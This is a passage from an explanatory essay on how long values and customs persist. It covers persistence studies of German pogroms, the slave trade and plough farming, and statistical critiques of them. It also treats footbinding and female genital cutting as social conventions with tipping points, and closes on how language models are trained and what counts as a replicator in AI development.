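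Text still changes on other platforms. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (Cheng, Quelle and Hale, 2026) examines 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories from January 2020 to November 2022. It groups posts with similar meanings into claims, and treats a claim as dead after thirty days without a new post. Long-lived claims have more time to change, so the most useful comparison uses only changes in the first 24 hours. Claims whose meaning shifted substantially in that time went on to last 27 per cent longer than claims that didn't shift, while small shifts made no difference. This need not contradict Dawkins's view that successful replicators need high copying fidelity, because a family of related posts lasted, not any one wording. The shifts may not have caused the claims to last longer. The analysis allows for how much attention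 each claim received at first, but a claim that touches on more of people's worries could both attract more rewording and stay interesting for longer.

Both studies counted posts, which are much easier to count than beliefs. The health-care slogan included a request to display it "for the rest of the day", and someone could do that without caring about health care the day after.

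## How long do values last, and what carries them?

Historical records let researchers follow values for much longer than Facebook posts do. In what economists call *persistence studies*, researchers test whether what people did in many places long ago predicts what their descendants, or the people who live in those places now, do and say today.

### German towns after the Black Death

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Christians in other towns did not attack them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) treated the massacres as a sign of medieval antisemitism and asked whether they predict persecution in the twentieth century. Of the 325 towns in their main sample, 235 had a pogrom between 1348 and 1350.

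| Twentieth-century measure | No medieval pogrom | Medieval pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 inhabitants | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns with an attack on their synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

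All five differences are in the same direction. The most striking, in the first row, is also the least reliable, because it compares 19 towns out of 232 with 1 out of 88. One more attack in the second group would have halved the ratio. Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, 213 had none in the 1920s.

Voigtländer and Voth also compared each pogrom town with towns about twenty miles away that had spared their Jews, which removes broad regional differences. The gap in 1920s attacks was still about eight percentage points, and the gap in the 1928 Nazi vote was just over one point. The link with Nazi votes weakened in 1930 and had vanished by 1933. Medieval pogroms therefore help predict who supported a small party that campaigned heavily on antisemitism, but not the mass vote the party won during the Depression.

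Most Jewish communities had disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. If hostility persisted, it lasted for generations in towns with hardly any Jews, where it had no obvious benefit. Voigtländer and Voth take this as support for Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents pass on their own preferences whether or not these are useful. Public customs may have helped keep the hostility alive. Passion plays blamed Jews for the death of Christ, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated the 1337 massacre of its Jews every year until 1968.

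These towns also took in few outsiders. Before 1820, newcomers made up about 2 per cent of a town's population in each generation. At that rate, after 19 generations about two thirds of a town's ancestry would still come from its medieval inhabitants. By contrast, cities that grew fast after 1750, mostly through immigration, show little or no connection between medieval and modern antisemitism. The same is true of the cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval alliance of northern trading towns. Southern towns open to trade also show a weaker connection, although on average they were no more tolerant than other southern towns.

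### Slave raids and ploughs

Mistrust could have a similar history in Africa, where people sometimes sold their neighbours and even their relatives to slave traders. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, found that people from ethnic groups that lost more members to the trade were less trusting in the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in African countries. They estimated each group's losses between 1400 and 1900 by dividing up national totals of people shipped, so the figures for individual groups are uncertain.

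The causation could run the other way if groups that already lacked trust had sold more of their members. To check, Nunn and Wantchekon used how far from the coast a person's ancestors lived, while allowing for how far from the coast the person lives now. Groups near the coast were easier to raid, and distance from the sea can't be a result of mistrust. The result held. This reasoning works only if living near the coast did not affect trust in another way, such as through other dealings with Europeans. Nunn and Wantchekon ran several tests for this and found no sign of it.

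Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an old idea that plough farming led to less equal views of gender. A plough takes more strength to handle than a hoe, so where people farmed with ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women in or near the home. People may then have come to see this division of labour as right, and gone on thinking so after they left the land. Alesina and colleagues found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes to gender, and that fewer of the women have jobs, run businesses or hold political office. Societies that already confined women to the home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the researchers also predicted plough use from whether the local soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing, and got similar results.

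### What do migrants' children inherit?

None of this shows that values themselves persisted. Women in a country may rarely work because its laws or employers discourage them, whatever people there believe. Economists try to separate the effect of values from that of laws and employers by studying the children of migrants. A woman raised in Chicago by parents from a country of plough farmers lives under the same laws, and can apply for the same jobs, as one whose parents came from a country of hoe farmers. If the two groups differ on average in how often they work, the difference probably comes from something their parents brought with them.

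Alesina and colleagues compared women in the United States and report that a family history of plough use is still strongly related to lower employment among women and to less equal attitudes about gender. Voigtländer and Voth cite a similar result from Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli, who found that birth rates in the parents' country of origin help to predict how many children the daughters of immigrants have.

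Nunn and Wantchekon applied the same logic to Africans who live away from their ancestors' home area. If mistrust is a reasonable response to bad courts or corrupt officials, it should depend mostly on how badly the slave trade damaged the place where a person lives now. If people learn it at home, it should depend mostly on what happened to their ancestors. Both factors mattered, but Nunn and Wantchekon attribute most of the effect to beliefs, values and other internal factors.

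Comparing migrants' children doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of values learned from parents. Emigrants aren't typical of their country, and they bring money and schooling with them as well as values. Many settle among others from the same place, so their children may learn values from neighbours rather than from their parents. The children also inherit their parents' genes, which could explain some of the resemblance. The method follows a value across only one or two generations, while the persistence in the German study spans more than twenty.

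### Could lasting conditions or genes explain it?

A town's attitudes can correlate across centuries without anyone passing them on. If a position on a trade route made its people tolerant in 1350, it could have made different people tolerant there in 1920. Voigtländer and Voth looked for such causes and found that navigable rivers, market rights and rule by a bishop had little or no direct connection with twentieth-century antisemitism. Allowing for these conditions did not weaken the link between medieval pogroms and later antisemitism. This makes a lasting local cause less likely, but they could allow only for conditions that somebody had recorded. Voth's later survey, *Persistence*, urges economists to take alternatives such as economic geography seriously instead of invoking culture out of habit.

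Genes are another possible carrier. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, researchers can estimate a trait's *heritability*, the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. They do this by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for conservatism correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 40 per cent. In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated it at 43 per cent for a general measure of conservatism among American twins. For identification with a political party, their estimate was only 14 per cent, and the twins' shared upbringing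 counted for much more.

Critics object that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate these estimates. Adoption studies avoid that problem, because adopted children don't get their genes from the parents who raise them. In 2021, Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families with grown-up children, and found that parents passed on most of the measured attitudes through both genes and upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing for general political orientation and egalitarianism.

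So genes probably explain some of the resemblance between parents and children that models of cultural transmission attribute to teaching. But they needn't explain differences between groups, because heritability describes variation within one population. The difference between two villages could come entirely from what their priests preached, even if genes accounted for much of the variation within each. Neighbouring German towns are unlikely to have differed much genetically. The effect of immigration can't distinguish genetic from cultural transmission, however, since newcomers would dilute a town's genes as well as its traditions.

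### Climate and respect for tradition

Theories of cultural evolution also predict where traditions should last longest. Suppose a farmer's inherited method is worth 10 to her if the climate is the same as in her parents' time and nothing if it has changed, while working out a new method is worth 7 in either case, allowing for failed attempts. She does better on average by following tradition if the chance that the climate has stayed the same is above 70 per cent. Over many generations, people in stable climates should therefore come to value tradition more.

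Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found that people whose ancestors had lived through more unstable climates thought tradition less important. They used temperature records from the year 500 to 1900, averaged the temperature over each 20-year generation, and measured how much these averages varied. They compared this with how important people said tradition was in the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in many countries since 1981. They report the same pattern among ethnic groups and the descendants of immigrants, and found that populations from stable climates had kept their traditions more over time.

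This is a better test of the theory than another correlation between past and present, because the theory predicts which populations should change least. But the evidence has since weakened. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) compared Giuliano and Nunn's description of their analysis of individuals with the code that produced the results, and found several major inconsistencies. Giuliano and Nunn published a correction that dealt with some of them, but Bertoli and colleagues say that others remain and affect a substantial share of the observations. When they made the code match the text, the relationship between ancestral climate and tradition became "more nuanced".

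### Kelly's critique

A more general objection is statistical. Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced each study's historical variable with random numbers that, like real data, were similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the random numbers could predict the modern outcome about as well as the historical variable did.

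Unrelated variables can correlate across places, partly because many things vary gradually across a map. Income in Italy falls from north to south, for example, so anything else that follows the same gradient will correlate with it. Neighbouring places also resemble each other, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulate 250 imaginary towns with two unrelated variables. With a realistic degree of resemblance between neighbours, the 250 towns provide about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would. A standard test that should find a significant relationship by chance in 5 per cent of simulations found one in 38 per cent.

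Conley and Kelly fit a flexible surface over the map so that broad geographical patterns aren't mistaken for the effects of history. They then divide the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and calculate the margin of error treating only the blocks as independent of one another. They applied this method to one main result from each of 30 studies, and only two remained significant at the usual level, a *p*-value below 0.05. A *p*-value is the chance of finding a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if none exists. The table gives the *p*-values for the studies discussed here.

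| Study | Observations | Original method | With a simple geographical trend | Conley and Kelly's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voigtländer and Voth (Nazi vote) | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon (trust in neighbours) | 17,644 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Alesina and colleagues (women's employment) | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Giuliano and Nunn (tradition) | 72 | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

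The result on mistrust weakens the most. It uses data on more than 17,000 people, but they belong to far fewer ethnic groups, and every member of a group is assigned the same figure for the slave trade. Conley and Kelly also added controls for malaria and for the three main cities of western Nigeria. The plough result is hard to separate from geography because latitude and world region alone account for 63 per cent of the variation in ancestral plough use. Giuliano and Nunn's result is weaker with a simple geographic trend than with a flexible one, so it depends a good deal on how one controls for geography.

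Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." Their method could easily miss a real but modest effect, because with four blocks an estimate has to be more than 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of about twice. They did not retest the comparisons of migrants' children, but those comparisons have the same weakness, because they distinguish the children by their parents' country of origin, and neighbouring countries tend to be alike.

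Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, had already answered Kelly's earlier paper. He concedes that researchers sometimes search for significant results or credit them to the wrong cause, but questions whether the statistical critiques are valid. He concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study how it works and when it fails. His own study of German towns is an example. It found that persistence failed in the cities that took in the most newcomers, which a broad geographical gradient would not explain. But subgroups are smaller than the whole sample, so the same doubts about margin of error apply to that finding.

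The economic historians Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) criticise the German study on other grounds, arguing that statistical and historical errors undermine it. *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman* (2022) answered an earlier version of their critique. By its account, they had alleged that the results depend on unusual towns in Bavaria and ignore the role of institutions. The response says that they tested only a small part of the evidence and used unduly restrictive methods. Conley and Kelly's work bears on the point about Bavaria. They estimated the effect separately in four parts of Germany, and the estimates varied too much to rule out an average effect of zero.

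### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Persistence studies measure differences between places, which can persist even when values change in all of them. If 60 per cent of people in one town and 40 per cent in another think that married women should stay at home, and both figures then fall by 30 points, the gap is still 20 points, but only a minority in each town still holds the view. Voigtländer and Voth point out that attitudes to working women, homosexuality and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s.

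Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked changes in values using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries moved further apart, although many social scientists had expected other countries to adopt Western values as they grew richer and more connected. Among the 40 questions they examined, answers diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable, and whether it is important for children to be obedient. Countries in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more permissive on these questions, while average views elsewhere stayed about the same.

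Not every kind of value diverged in this way. In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that how fast values diverged on a question was related to how much it concerned individual freedom versus obedience to the group, but not to how much it concerned religious versus secular values.

Growing richer did not have the same effect everywhere. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports that income per person rose by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard also came to seem less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the forty years, so present conditions still matter. But proximity became a better predictor of shared values over time, as neighbouring countries grew more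 alike while the world as a whole grew apart. If that continues, neighbouring countries will provide even less independent evidence, which will make Kelly's problem worse.

Genes can't explain changes this fast, because a country's genes hardly change in forty years. Genes could still influence which individuals adopt a new attitude first. Learning from parents can't explain the changes alone either, since a population whose children copied their parents' views would keep the same views overall. People must have learned from others or changed their minds. The surveys don't show which, and they can't show whether the divergence has continued since 2022. The World Values Survey scheduled its next wave for 2024 to 2026.

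### How much does the past explain?

In the German study, the correlations between medieval pogroms and the six modern measures of antisemitism range from 0.11 to 0.23. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in each modern measure that the pogroms account for, which is about 1 to 5 per cent. Even if the statistics are sound, then, whether a town's inhabitants murdered Jews in 1349 leaves about 95 per cent or more of the variation between towns unexplained on each measure. Both the medieval and modern measures are crude, and the medieval one records only whether a town had a known pogrom. Better measures of what people believed would probably give a stronger link.

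Yet even a weak correlation implies considerable stability if people passed the attitude down from one generation to the next. About 23 generations separate the Black Death from the 1920s. If the correlation between towns' levels of antisemitism in successive generations was 0.93, the correlation over the whole period would be 0.93 to the power of 23, or about 0.19. If it was 0.8, which is still high, the correlation over the whole period would be less than 0.01. Towns would therefore have had to keep nearly the same relative positions for six centuries, as they might under conformity or determined parental teaching. A lasting local condition could produce the same attitude afresh in each generation, without such faithful transmission.

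The best evidence for values lasting centuries concerns whom to trust, whom to treat as an outsider and what work is proper for women. In each case, it is the difference between groups that may have lasted, and the evidence is strongest for small towns that few people moved to. Views on divorce, homosexuality and children's obedience have changed much faster, in some countries within a single lifetime. This comparison probably makes values look more durable than they are, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link with the past, and because researchers choose old attitudes that still seem to matter. Few economists, for example, have looked for towns where people still condemn lending money at interest, as medieval Christians widely did.

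## Why do some practices last for centuries and then end within a generation?

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, then stopped within about a generation in one district after another. Slow drift in people's values would not normally produce this pattern. Game theory offers an explanation for both the long survival and the sudden end, based on the evolutionarily stable strategy. This is the idea behind Dawkins's example of hawks and doves, which he took from the British biologist John Maynard Smith.

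### Stable but not best

Maynard Smith defined such a strategy by comparing payoffs. Write *E*(*S*, *T*) for the average payoff, in offspring, to an animal that plays strategy *S* against one that plays *T*. Then *S* is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative *T*,

$$E(S,S) > E(T,S),$$

or if those two payoffs are equal and *E*(*S*, *T*) is greater than *E*(*T*, *T*). A rare newcomer meets *S* nearly every time, so what matters most is how well it does against *S*. If it does equally well, the rare meetings between newcomers decide the matter. The definition doesn't ask whether everyone would be better off under some other strategy.

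The same reasoning applies to human customs if payoffs are whatever people care about and people can switch. Suppose that people meet in random pairs and follow custom A or custom B. Two people who both follow A get 1 each, two who both follow B get 3 each, and a mismatched pair get nothing. If a share *p* of the population follows B, a follower of A can expect 1 − *p* and a follower of B can expect 3*p*. When 1 per cent follow B, that comes to 0.99 for A and 0.03 for B, so A is stable even though everyone would be three times better off under B. B pays more only when

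$$3p > 1 - p,$$

that is, when more than a quarter of people follow it.

Suppose also that each custom's share in the next round is proportional to its present share multiplied by its average payoff. If 20 per cent of people start with B, its share falls to 16, 10 and 3 per cent over three rounds. If 30 per cent start with B, its share rises to 36, 48, 71 and 95 per cent over four. A can therefore last indefinitely and still collapse quickly once enough people leave it. The average payoff drops during the change, from 1 when everyone follows A to 0.75 when a quarter follow B. People in this model keep to the majority because a mismatch lowers their payoff, whereas in conformist transmission they adopt the common view even if dissent carries no penalty.

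The political scientist Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, uses driving to illustrate the problem. In September 1967, Sweden switched all its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning. When a religious party in Pakistan told only the pious to drive on the right, it had to withdraw the order within two weeks because of accidents.

### Footbinding as a marriage convention

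Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention of this kind. When a girl was about six, her mother bent the four smaller toes under each foot and used tight bandages to force the sole towards the heel. This caused years of pain, and sometimes gangrene or death. The first clear record is an eleventh-century poem about a dancer. Mackie thinks the custom began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many wives and concubines faithful, and that lower-ranking families copied it in the hope of marrying their daughters to higher-ranking men. There is little evidence about the custom's origins, but his account of why it lasted doesn't depend on them. Once men's families expected brides with bound feet, even parents who hated the custom risked leaving a daughter unmarried if they didn't bind her feet. China's Manchu rulers issued edicts against it in 1665 and 1847, and both failed.

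In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it supplied husbands for the daughters. In the example above, followers of B do badly at first because they rarely meet one another. If 10 per cent of people follow B but deal only among themselves, each gets 3 instead of 0.3. A real pledge society must also be large enough to offer a reasonable choice of partners. Chinese reformers set one up in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members.

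Reformers also explained the harm that binding did and pointed out that no other country practised it. If such a campaign halved the value of following A together, from 1 to 0.5, the tipping point in the example would fall from 25 per cent to about 14. Opinion could therefore shift for years with no visible effect, until a group that had been too small was suddenly large enough. So Mackie advises reformers to measure attitudes instead of behaviour. But by that measure, a campaign that changed only what people told interviewers would look just as successful.

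In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to girls growing up at the time, because women with bound feet lived on for decades. Mackie doubts that general modernisation ended footbinding, since family life changed much later and more slowly. Parents still chose the partner for 54 per cent of city dwellers who married between 1900 and 1938.

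### Did factories end it?

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Bossen and Gates draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue instead that foot-binding kept small girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork for their families to sell. When factories made the same goods more cheaply, mothers lost their reason to bind. One woman they quote, from Shaanxi, remembered both marriage and work as motives. Her mother said that nobody would want a bride with such big feet, bound them, and then sat her down to spin.

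Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed surveys of about 7,500 women born before 1943, mostly in inland villages. In Sichuan, girls who did handwork for income had about 65 per cent higher odds of having bound feet than girls who didn't, after allowing for county, birth year, literacy and family wealth. The estimate for 11 other provinces was similar but less certain. In those provinces, girls whose mothers had bound feet had about six times the odds of having bound feet themselves, a much stronger association than the one with handwork. This could be because mothers passed on a belief in the custom, or only because they knew how to do the binding.

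Women who had heard of a ban when they were girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips therefore doubt that bans and campaigns ended the practice. But parents made the decision, and the survey recorded only what their daughters remembered. Mackie also gives the bans little credit. A more serious problem for him is that the women Gates had surveyed earlier almost never recalled any campaign. He replies in a footnote that the pledge societies may have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. That is possible, but he gives no evidence that villagers changed their expectations about marriage before handwork lost its value.

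Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also cite earlier research which found that, for most rural women, bound feet made little difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family. This weakens the claim that binding was necessary for marriage in the early twentieth century. It is weaker evidence about 1850, because by the time these women married, many of their neighbours had natural feet and the disadvantage of having them may already have shrunk.

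Evidence from Taiwan supports both explanations. The share of adult women there with bound feet fell from about 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, so many women must have removed their bindings, which was painful. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, link this to sugarcane, which needed more female labour than rice. Places already abandoning the custom might have been quicker to plant cane, so they used private railways that carried only cane to isolate its effect. A typical difference between townships in the spread of cane (one standard deviation) raised the share of women who had unbound their feet by about 19 percentage points. They also found that women of the Hoklo majority, who practised footbinding, were less likely to have bound feet where more of the Hakka minority lived. This fits the marriage explanation, because Hakka men didn't look for brides with bound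 feet.

Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, likewise conclude that competition for husbands encouraged footbinding and that the loss of women's labour discouraged it. The labour and convention explanations are compatible if earnings from handwork were part of what families gained from footbinding. In that case, when factories removed those earnings, fewer families had to abandon the custom before the rest followed. The labour explanation is less able to explain why footbinding disappeared for good while other customs concerning women came and went, a difference Gates herself noticed. Once enough families had abandoned the convention, it would not return just because handwork became profitable again.

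### Female genital cutting

Mackie predicted in 1996 that public pledges would also help end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. As evidence that families were trapped, he cited a survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 per cent thought the practice should end, but 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned it for their own daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had come up with the pledge independently. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that lead up to public declarations.

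Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a draft of an article that *Science* published in 2015, tested the theory in Sudan. In their model, cutting costs a family *c* and a marriage is worth *b*, but only families with the same practice can marry. Cutting pays as long as the share of families that cut is above

$$\frac{b + c}{2b}.$$

If *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, two matched families get 1 each if both cut and 3 each if neither does, as in the earlier example. But a family that cuts and finds no match now gets −2, so the convention collapses once more than a sixth of families have stopped cutting, instead of a quarter as before. Whatever the numbers, we should expect either nearly all or nearly none of the families who marry among themselves to cut.

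The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the state of Gezira. Parents might conceal the truth about cutting, so the researchers did not rely on them. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, so photographers took pictures of the girls' toenails. Doctors also asked about cutting during a routine medical examination. The rate of cutting was 100 per cent in one community. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't.

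Defenders of the theory can reply that the village may be the wrong unit. The campaign group Orchid Project, answering a different study, argued that a norm holds within a family's reference group, the people whose views it considers when deciding. A village could contain two such groups with opposite norms. Efferson and colleagues had tested for this by measuring how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. The Sudanese data therefore count strongly against a pure coordination account, at least in Gezira.

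Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso to argue that households differ in how many others must stop female genital cutting before they will. In Colby News' *Beyond the Tipping Point*, she gives the example of one household that would stop once half the community had and another that would wait for 70 per cent. Suppose that in a village of ten families, three would stop whatever the others did, four would stop once half had, and three would stop once 70 per cent had. The first three stop and the other seven continue. If a programme then persuades two of the middle four, half the village has stopped, so the other two follow, and then the last three. But if the last three were unwilling to stop whatever the others did, the practice would continue in those families.

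The effect of a public declaration therefore depends on who attends. If only the three willing families come, nobody else has a reason to change. Vogt raised this risk in a University of Zurich announcement of the Sudanese results.

Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, found signs that people influence each other's views on cutting, but not of a coordination norm. Among 5,163 adults, those who wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law tended to be linked through friendship, respect or borrowing money. But only 6.3 per cent wanted it, and only 0.5 per cent thought their neighbours would approve. Some people probably hid their views, since cutting is illegal in Ethiopia and indirect questioning in 2016 had put support at 22 per cent. The practice had also been declining for years, so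 the survey can't show what sustained it when it was nearly universal.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

Experimenters can create a convention and then try to overturn it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. The researchers paid people who matched their partner and fined those who didn't, and every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name.

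The new name failed in the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using it at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other participants adopted it. In one comparison, one more confederate was enough for the new name to succeed.

The experiment's tipping point matches the quarter in the earlier example only because of the payoffs chosen for that example. If B were worth no more than A, the tipping point would be a half, and if it were worth nine times as much, a tenth. In the experiment both names paid the same, so a quarter was enough for a different reason. In the researchers' model, people choose whichever name has been more common among their last dozen or so partners. If a quarter of partners use the new name, the chance that most of a person's last twelve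 partners used it is about one in 70. If 15 per cent do, the chance is only about one in 1,500. Participants who switch then help to persuade others, while the confederates never abandon the new name.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model it rises when people remember more of their past encounters, though it stays well below half. Earlier researchers had suggested anything from 10 to 40 per cent. The experiment shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but nobody in it had a reason to care which name won, whereas a parent who thinks God requires a practice has a reason to keep it.

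### Expectations about others and values of one's own

The example with A and B can include people who care about A for its own sake. Suppose following A gives someone an extra satisfaction of *v*, whatever her partner does. She then prefers B only when its share is above (1 + *v*)/4. If *v* is 1, she waits until more than half the population follows B, and if *v* is 3 or more, she never changes. People with different values of *v* would have different thresholds, as Novak's households do.

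People follow a convention because of what they expect from others, but it can look just like a practice that expresses a value they hold themselves. The difference should appear when someone challenges the practice. Private argument does little against a convention, because a person who comes to dislike it still loses by abandoning it alone. Credible news that everyone else is abandoning it can end it within a few years. That news gives someone who holds a value herself no reason to give it up, but she might do so if she learned, for example, that her religion doesn't require the practice. Since people are persuaded at different times, such a value should usually decline gradually and leave some holders who can teach it to their children.

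Many people probably have both kinds of reason. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe an experiment that tested four versions of a film about a Sudanese family on 7,729 people in 122 communities. In one version the relatives argued about whether cutting was healthy, feminine or required by Islam. In another they argued about marriage prospects, in a third about both, and in the last about neither. A week later, the film with both arguments had clearly improved attitudes towards uncut girls, compared with the film that had neither. The film about marriage had a smaller and less certain effect, and the one about health, femininity and Islam had no clear effect. The researchers measured attitudes but not what parents went on to do.

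Migration is another test, because people who move can leave their neighbours' expectations behind. Mackie reports that Nubians who practised infibulation, in which the wound is sewn almost shut, adopted a milder form of cutting when they mixed with other Egyptians. Egyptian Copts who moved to Sudanese cities took up infibulation. Both groups seem to have followed local expectations more than a value of their own. Efferson and colleagues also found that Sudanese immigrants in Switzerland viewed uncut girls more favourably than people in Sudan did. Much of that difference probably arose because people who already held such views were more likely to emigrate.

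## When an AI is trained, what is copied, what varies and what is selected?

Families that moved could adopt their new neighbours' customs or reconsider their own. AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their dispositions differently. Engineers train a model, copy it exactly onto many machines, and later build a replacement. A value is a lasting disposition, so a model that reliably tells users unwelcome truths can have a value whether or not it feels anything. That disposition could spread because people copy the model, because they prefer it to other models, or because training puts the same disposition into each new model.

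### How a language model is made

A language model predicts how a text continues, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A computer makes each prediction by combining the text with the model's *weights*, usually billions of numbers, in a fixed pattern. In *pretraining*, the weights start out random, and the computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026).

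A model trained to continue text can continue a sermon, a sales pitch or a confession in the manner of someone who might have written it. In *post-training*, engineers narrow this range. They show the model examples of good replies, or have people or other models score the replies it writes, and adjust the weights to make replies like the best ones more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, some of an honest chatbot's honesty comes from honest people and characters in the pretraining text.

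In *deployment*, a company runs many copies of the finished weights at once to answer different users. The weights normally stay fixed during these conversations. If a user gets a model to change a stated opinion, the change carries over to later conversations only when the company trains on that exchange or the system saves notes from it.

### What could the replicator be?

People copy several things when they build AI systems. Each is a replicator only if its copies inherit changes to it.

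Weights pass this test easily, because if someone alters a few of the numbers and copies the file, the copies carry the alteration. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that cells make at most about one error in every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Evolution depends on such errors. A computer can copy a weight file with no errors, so nearly all the variation among weights comes from engineers who train copies further or start again from random numbers. When they start again, the new model inherits nothing directly from the old weights, even if the company sells it under the same name.

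Training text is also a replicator, and was one long before AI, since people copy books and web pages along with any changes editors made. But a model doesn't store most of its training text word for word. When a model recommends thrift, it has probably rebuilt the idea from many passages rather than copied it from one, much as children rebuild grammar from the speech they hear. Text that one model writes can still pass traits to another model trained on it.

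Training methods spread as code, which engineers copy exactly, and as ideas, which they reconstruct. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow one another's innovations so freely that the lines of descent become tangled. If methods are what is copied, a model's values would be among their effects, as dark wings are an effect of a gene. A company that adopted a rival's method might get a model with some of the same dispositions without seeing the rival's weights.

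Some developers write a description of the character they want a model to have and use it in training. People can copy and edit this document, so it counts as a replicator, but the trained model isn't a copy of it. Suppose training makes the model more deferential than the description asks. The document doesn't change, so it can't pass the extra deference on to the next model, just as a parent's genes don't pass on a scar. The next model could acquire the extra deference only in another way, for instance if engineers used the deferential model to write its training examples.

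Finally, the products that people buy combine weights with instructions, filters, a price and a brand. These products are better candidates for Hull's interactor than for a replicator, because their success determines how many copies people make of their components. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users, and the company replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's technology therefore spread into a competing product.

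### Gradient descent changes one model

Nearly all training of language models uses *gradient descent*. The computer measures the model's error on some text, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that would. For example, if a model has a single weight *w* and its error is (*w* − 3)², the slope of the error is 2(*w* − 3). If *w* starts at 1 and each step is a tenth of the slope, *w* moves to 1.4, then 1.72, then 1.98, and approaches 3.

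There is only one model throughout, so no version can leave more copies than another. To reach 3 by selection, an engineer could make a hundred copies with random changes to *w*, keep the few with the smallest error, copy those with further random changes, and repeat. Researchers have long evolved neural networks this way, but it is not how companies normally train large language models.

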